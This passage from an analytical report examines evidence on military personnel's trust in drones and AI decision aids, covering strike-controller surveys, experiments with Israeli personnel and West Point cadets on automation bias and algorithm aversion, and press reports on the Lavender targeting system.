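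These figures show that controllers were willing to use drones near friendly troops, but the Sirte figure doesn't contradict the 90% preference for piloted aircraft. It is the share of Reaper strikes that were danger close, whereas survey respondents said which aircraft they would choose for such a strike. In a hypothetical battle, 70 of 100 Reaper strikes might be danger close, while piloted aircraft make another 630 danger-close strikes. Controllers would then have used piloted aircraft for 630 of 700 danger-close strikes, or 90%.

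The Manbij figure is better evidence because it compares drones with other aircraft. But a controller may still have chosen a drone because its missile had a small warhead, or because no other aircraft was free. Anderson and colleagues argue that a drone is better for hitting one fighter in an alley and a fighter jet is better for destroying a building. If so, a general preference for piloted aircraft is a poor predictor of which aircraft a controller would choose for a particular strike.

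The drone crews also raise good objections to the sample. It included fires observers, who cannot themselves direct a strike, and about half of the Marine controllers were aircrew from piloted aircraft. Macdonald and Schneider found people through earlier respondents (snowball sampling), which tends to recruit friends with similar views. But the drone crews were defending their own work, and their combat records do not include what controllers thought of the aircraft they used.

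Lushenko cites the preference for piloted aircraft in his 2026 article but did not test it again, because the systems he compared differed in whether they operated in the air, on the ground or in space, not in where a pilot sat. No later survey appears to have given strike controllers the same choice. Macdonald and Schneider call their results a snapshot. The results are reasonable evidence that many controllers disliked relying on drones in 2014, but weak evidence that controllers avoided drones afterwards.

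### From a rating to a decision in combat

Part of the argument was about what "trust" means. Macdonald and Schneider define confidence as the belief that a drone can do the job, and trust as willingness to use it. In this report's terms, their "confidence" is trust and their "trust" is closer to reliance, although people were only predicting their own reliance. Lushenko defines trust as a decision to use a technology because it seems reliable, but respondents to his survey gave a rating and did not make a decision.

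A trust rating is most likely to predict behaviour when people have a choice and time to make it. Senior officers choose equipment and write rules, so their distrust can affect crews who don't share it. After the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, commanders who had lost confidence in the system barred every battery from firing without permission. A strike controller who can choose between two aircraft may also pick the one they said they preferred.

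Ratings are much less useful for predicting what a crew will do with a minute left and only one system to use. Lushenko acknowledges that his survey did not reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a crisis. Officers in the survey also knew how precise each system was, while Gettysburg's watch team did not know that their IFF was failing. In the student ship-steering experiments, stated trust predicted reliance fairly poorly, even though the students were in no danger.

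A rating also can't show whether someone would follow good advice and reject bad advice. Suppose, again with invented figures, that two officers both rate a system 3 out of 5 and that its advice is good half the time. One follows 90% of the good advice and 20% of the bad. The other can't tell good advice from bad and follows 55% of each. Both follow the system 55% of the time, but the first makes the right choice in 85% of cases and the second in only 50%. To distinguish them, an experimenter would have to give each officer good and bad advice and record each decision.

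## Experiments that give soldiers and cadets a machine's advice on a target

Two teams published experiments in 2026 that recorded decisions as well as opinions. One asked Israeli military personnel to approve or refuse strikes, using a replica of a real targeting system. The other asked American army cadets whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, then gave them advice and let them change their answer. The Israeli participants were warier of the machine than of a human analyst, whereas the cadets seemed to use the advice sensibly. The findings conflict less than they appear to, partly because the two teams meant different things by "algorithm aversion".

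### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

In *Black Box Warfare*, published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution in July 2026, Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky rebuilt the interface and functions of a decision-support system that a military uses for targeting. They tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Under the plan described in University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, participants assess intelligence about a target in a simulated scenario, and the intelligence comes from either AI or human analysts. If everything else on the screen is the same, any difference in approval must come from the source or from chance.

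Shereshevsky's team found that participants approved strikes more readily on advice from human intelligence officers than on advice from a machine, especially when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, meaning harm to civilians and their property. Many legal scholars had expected people to defer to the machine. Shereshevsky complains that they repeat this assumption so often that it risks becoming conventional wisdom, although hardly anyone has tested it.

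More detailed information eliminated this gap, according to Shereshevsky. According to the abstract, explaining the AI's recommendation only reduced the aversion, and it also made people evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully. Neither account gives approval rates or figures for how certain people were of their decisions. Without approval rates, readers cannot tell whether the gap was closer to two percentage points, which would change few decisions in a war, or to twenty, which would change many.

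A reader's comment under the Schneier on Security post gives more details, but they are second-hand and best treated as leads to check. According to the comment, only participants in the second experiment saw source data, three items for each strike. If so, the effect of explanations comes from comparing two experiments, and other differences between them could account for part of it. The reader also reports that men, political conservatives and people who felt vengeful towards the enemy approved more strikes, and that participants' certainty was related to their technological literacy.

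The experiments by Shereshevsky's team compared deference to software with deference to a person, so his claim that they found no automation bias should be treated with some caution. Participants could approve fewer strikes when software recommended them than when an officer did, and still approve many bad ones. A test for automation bias needs some recommendations that participants could recognise as wrong, and neither account mentions any.

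### Was refusing the strike a mistake?

Refusing an AI-recommended strike is an error only if the recommendation deserved approval. When a strike will kill civilians, there is no set correct answer against which to judge the refusal. The law forbids civilian harm that is excessive compared with the expected military advantage, and Shereshevsky notes that this standard leaves commanders broad discretion.

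The larger gap at high collateral damage might look like an emotional reaction to machines, but consistent reasoning could also produce it. Suppose, as a crude simplification with invented numbers, that an officer approves a strike when

chance that the target is genuine × military value > expected civilian harm

with value and harm on the same scale. A genuine target is worth 10 units. The officer thinks that human analysts are right about 90% of their targets and the software about 80%, so the strike is worth 9 units on an analyst's word and 8 on the software's. If the expected civilian harm is 2 units, the officer approves both strikes. If it is 8.5, the officer approves only the analyst's. The officer has the same opinion of the software both times, but it affects the decision only when the decision is close.

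Whether this officer is making a mistake depends on whether the software is less accurate than the analysts. Press reports give some reason for caution with one real system, Lavender, which the Israeli military used in Gaza. It gives a percentage score for how likely a Palestinian is to belong to a militant group, according to the NZ Herald. Officers accepted that it was right only 90% of the time, according to reporting by +972 Magazine and Local Call that Common Dreams summarises. Someone who had heard that figure had good reason to hesitate before a strike that would kill many bystanders. But to justify trusting a human analyst more, they would also need to know how often analysts were wrong.

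Explanations made people more willing to approve strikes, which fits caution better than prejudice against machines. People who simply disliked machines would presumably have kept refusing after seeing the evidence, but people who refused because they couldn't judge an unexplained recommendation would have become more willing to approve. The explanations may also just have been persuasive. In the student drone experiments, explanations helped people accept good advice but didn't reliably help them reject bad advice. To test for this with strikes, an experiment would have to include some recommendations based on weak evidence and check whether explanations led people to approve fewer of them.

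Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany, a fellow legal scholar, discuss rules that would require some of this caution. One rule would presume an AI-assisted strike illegal if the civilian harm exceeded a fixed threshold. Another would allow such strikes only against high-value targets. Shereshevsky admits that "high value" is hard to define and that an enemy might hide more of its forces among civilians. If states adopted the first rule, an officer who refused AI-recommended strikes because of high collateral damage would often just be obeying the law.

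### The cadets' first and second answers

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports an experiment that used a task with a right answer. In May 2025 the researchers invited 529 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point to complete a survey for a tiny amount of course credit, and 236 did. Lauren Kahn also co-wrote the earlier comparison of Patriot and Aegis.

The cadets learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did five easier rounds and five harder ones, with a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds and part of the picture obscured. Most rounds had three steps:

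1. The cadet identified the aircraft as friendly or enemy.
2. The cadet received a second identification from a supposed team member, either an AI or a human analyst. The text described this adviser either as extensively tested and trained for the conditions or as still undergoing testing and training.
3. The screen reminded the cadet of the first answer, and the cadet kept or changed it.

In roughly one round in nine, cadets received no advice and could not change their answers. The researchers decided at random whether the advice would be right, so it was right about half the time, regardless of who or what gave it and how well tested the adviser was said to be.

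In the harder rounds, one of the three features could be completely hidden, so the cadets could not always check the advice. Kahn and colleagues therefore measured bias and aversion only in the easier rounds with AI advice. They sorted these rounds into four outcomes by whether the advice was right and whether the cadet changed an answer to match it.

| | AI's advice was right | AI's advice was wrong |
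|---|---|---|
| Person changed answer to match | Correct use | Automation bias |
| Person did not | Algorithm aversion | Correct rejection |

They then compared the cadets with 702 members of the public aged 25 or younger who had attended university. The next table gives the main results.

| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Changed answer after AI advice | 6.5% | 12.1% |
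| Changed answer after a human analyst's advice | 6.1% | 11.1% |
| Automation bias, as a share of easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Automation bias, as a share of those rounds with wrong advice (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Algorithm aversion, as a share of easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The adjusted estimates are more informative than the first pair of bias figures, because people can follow wrong advice only in rounds where the advice is wrong. Their 95% confidence intervals don't overlap (4.4% to 12.1% for the cadets, 15.0% to 21.3% for the public). Defense One (2026) describes one hypothesis that the pressures of battle would make military people more inclined to trust faulty advice. The cadets were less inclined to trust it than the public, but a short time limit in a survey creates much less pressure than battle.

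Even the adjusted figures may understate the gap between the cadets and the public. With only two possible answers, only people who start with the right one can switch to the wrong one. If people were right as often in the easier rounds as in practice, the cadets gave up a right answer about 11% of the time when the AI contradicted it (8.3 ÷ 0.77), and the public about 35% of the time (18.2 ÷ 0.52).

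The practice scores also suggest an explanation that has little to do with AI. The public scored 52%, barely better than guessing. People who are guessing have no strong reason to prefer their own answer, so it is reasonable for them to change it when somebody contradicts them. The cadets could do the task, so they had more reason to stand by what they had seen. The difference between the groups remained after a statistical adjustment for practice scores, but those scores came from only five rounds and are a crude measure of skill.

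### What the 44% counts

The result for algorithm aversion is much weaker. The published numbers suggest that Kahn and colleagues counted cadets as averse for not switching their answer, even if they had identified the aircraft correctly and then learned that the AI agreed. The researchers treat the result as evidence that people discount correct advice far more often than they accept wrong advice, and that whatever protected the cadets from bias did not make them more willing to follow good advice.

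The 236 cadets did 10 rounds each, with AI advice in 44% of them, and half the rounds were easier ones:

236 × 10 × 0.44 × 0.5 ≈ 519

The cadets' percentages are based on 516 rounds, so they seem to cover nearly every easier round with AI advice, including those in which the AI agreed with the cadet. The AI was right in about half of these rounds, or 258. If all 229 recorded cases of aversion were real rejections of right advice, the cadets must have misidentified at least 229 of those 258 aircraft (89%) at first, just after identifying 77% of the practice aircraft correctly. In most of the 229 cases, the cadet probably already agreed with the AI.

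Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't fully separate distrust from confidence in one's first answer. If it also counts agreement as rejection, the 44% and 45% figures barely measure distrust, and they are similar mainly because the AI was right equally often for both groups.

Comparing AI with human advice is a better test, and *Black Box Warfare* makes the same comparison. The cadets changed their answers about equally often after AI and human advice, as did the public, and the difference was not statistically significant in either group. This experiment therefore found no algorithm aversion by the usual definition. The overall switching rates are less certain, because those in the paper's summary tables are roughly twice as high as those in its text. In both sets of figures, the cadets switched a little over half as often as the public.

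The adviser's description affected the cadets, who changed their answer in 8.5% of rounds when it was described as well tested and in 4.6% when it was not. Kahn and colleagues regard this as a sign of calibrated trust, and it is sensible to listen more to a tested system. But the adviser described as well tested was right no more often than the other one, so the cadets had adjusted their trust to an uninformative label, and ten rounds gave them little chance to discover this. A crew told that its new software has passed its tests is in much the same position until it has used the software for some time.

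### Does knowing about AI help?

The comparison group came from an earlier experiment by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who in 2022 gave the same task to 9,000 adults in the United States, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom, and cities in China and Russia. They found a pattern like the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. People with the least AI background were slightly averse to the algorithm. Automation bias appeared among those who knew a little and levelled off among those who knew the most.

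Few people in that study knew much about AI. Only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions correctly, compared with 33 of the 236 cadets. The questions may have been badly chosen, since the researchers found that they were hard for respondents, but the group with the highest score was still small.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets did better partly because they were further along this curve, but their analysis gives the idea little support. When they compared the two groups directly, neither knowledge of AI nor attitudes towards it predicted who would follow wrong advice. The groups' average trust scores were also nearly identical (0.61 for the cadets and 0.59 for the public, on a scale from 0 to 1), although the public made the error about twice as often. The cadets were more enthusiastic about AI's benefits and more worried about its dangers. On balance, the cadets disagreed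 that AI is more accurate than people, while the public agreed.

Military training could plausibly explain the cadets' results, but the study didn't test this. The cadets all attended one American academy and 72% were men, while the public respondents came from nine countries and most were women. The two surveys were also three years apart, and AI tools became far more familiar in that time. The analysis adjusted for sex and age but not for country, and it could not separate the effect of the year from that of being a cadet. Testing the same cadets at the start and end of their training would give a much clearer answer.

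### Why the Israeli personnel distrusted the machine more

The stakes probably explain part of the difference. In the cadets' scenario, mislabelling an aircraft killed nobody, whereas the Israeli participants were deciding whether to authorise killing. Their preference for human intelligence was strongest when more civilians were at risk.

Being able to check the target for themselves may matter just as much to people. The cadets could look at the wings and tail, so they had less reason to care whether the advice came from software or a person. The Australian Army Research Centre describes experiments on decisions to shoot in which AI-generated input similarly made no detectable difference. The participants seemed confident enough in what they could see. The Israeli participants presumably had no independent view of the target, so they had to rely on the source's reputation. Once they had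 more detailed information, they stopped favouring the human analysts.

The participants' experience may also have contributed. Many Israeli personnel had presumably heard about AI targeting in Gaza, including its errors, and some may have seen it used. But the two experiments differ in nationality, stakes, task and the evidence on screen, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered most. Giving both tasks to both groups would separate some of these explanations.

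### Twenty seconds for each target

The best-known report about Lavender is hard to reconcile with aversion to a machine's advice. In April 2024, +972 Magazine reported that officers had served as a "rubber stamp" for the system's choices. One source, quoted in Outside the Beltway's *Israel Used AI Machine ‘Lavender’ To Target Hamas*, said they normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing. Fortune (2024) noted that all the sources were unnamed and that it could not verify their accounts. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorist operatives and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence.

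The report may be wrong or incomplete. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by The Washington Post, think early accounts that operators had only seconds to decide were probably incorrect. The NZ Herald describes a slower process in which an analyst vets each recommendation and a senior officer then adds it to a bank of targets. But that process applies to places such as tunnels and rocket sites, while the 20-second claim is about people, so both could be accurate. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) also considers the Israeli military's account and the press reports at least partly compatible. The accounts differ on how much checking followed the machine's initial output.

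If the 20-second figure is right, automation bias is only one possible reason for it. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* suggests that bias probably combined with fatigue and pressure to produce large numbers of targets. The same +972 report says that the army gave sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists, without requiring officers to check the machine's reasons or the raw intelligence. One officer defended this by arguing that careful work on suspected junior militants was a poor use of time. An officer who skipped a check under this policy may have been following orders rather than trusting the software too much.

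This explanation seems the most likely, because the reported orders would have led to quick approvals whatever individual officers thought of the machine. +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel's AI-powered warfare* also holds people responsible, particularly the commanders who relaxed the criteria. But the evidence for the policy comes from the same unnamed sources as the 20-second figure, so anyone who doubts one has reason to doubt the other.

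The number of targets alone did not make hurried reviews necessary. According to *Black Box Warfare*, as quoted by a commenter on Schneier on Security, Lavender produced more than 37,000 targets in the early weeks of the war. Reviewing 37,000 targets would take about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, or about 6,200 hours at ten minutes each. A large army could find the 26 people needed to complete the longer reviews in a month of eight-hour days.

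The experiments and the press reports could both be right. Suppose, to use invented figures, that officers approve 92% of the targets that human analysts propose and 85% of those that software proposes. They would be showing algorithm aversion while still approving most of the software's proposals. Officers may also behave differently after approving hundreds of targets on a night shift than in a study, where they consider a few scenarios, know that researchers will read their answers and have no quota to meet.

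### How much applies at sea and in the air

Neither study isolates naval or air crews. The cadets will become army officers, and the published summaries of the Israeli work do not separate its participants by service. The West Point task involved aircraft, but a sailor in a combat information center usually sees a track with a height and speed, with no picture of the wings to check against the software's answer. The sailor's situation is therefore closer to that of the Israeli participants before they received the extra information.

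Refusing is also more dangerous when a ship is under attack. A captain who refuses to fire at an approaching missile may lose the ship within a minute, whereas an officer who refuses a planned strike can often ask for more intelligence and decide again the next day. The Israeli result therefore gives little reason to expect naval crews to reject a machine's warning in self-defence. It applies better to planned strikes, and perhaps to the air battle managers' choice of targets, where there is time to reconsider.

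The order in which people see the information also matters. The cadets had to give an answer before they saw any advice, and they rarely changed it. On a ship that uses automatic identification rules, the software may label a track before anybody has looked at it, and the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado saw a missile symbol from the start. People who see the machine's answer first may never form an independent judgement. The West Point figures could therefore understate how often a real crew would accept a wrong label. A ship's display could likewise hide the software's label until an operator had entered one, but this would take seconds that a crew under missile attack may not have.

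The West Point study also had to leave out errors of omission. When no advice arrived, the cadets moved on to the next aircraft without answering a second time, so the results can't show how people respond to a gap in a machine's output, like the one that misled Gettysburg's crew.
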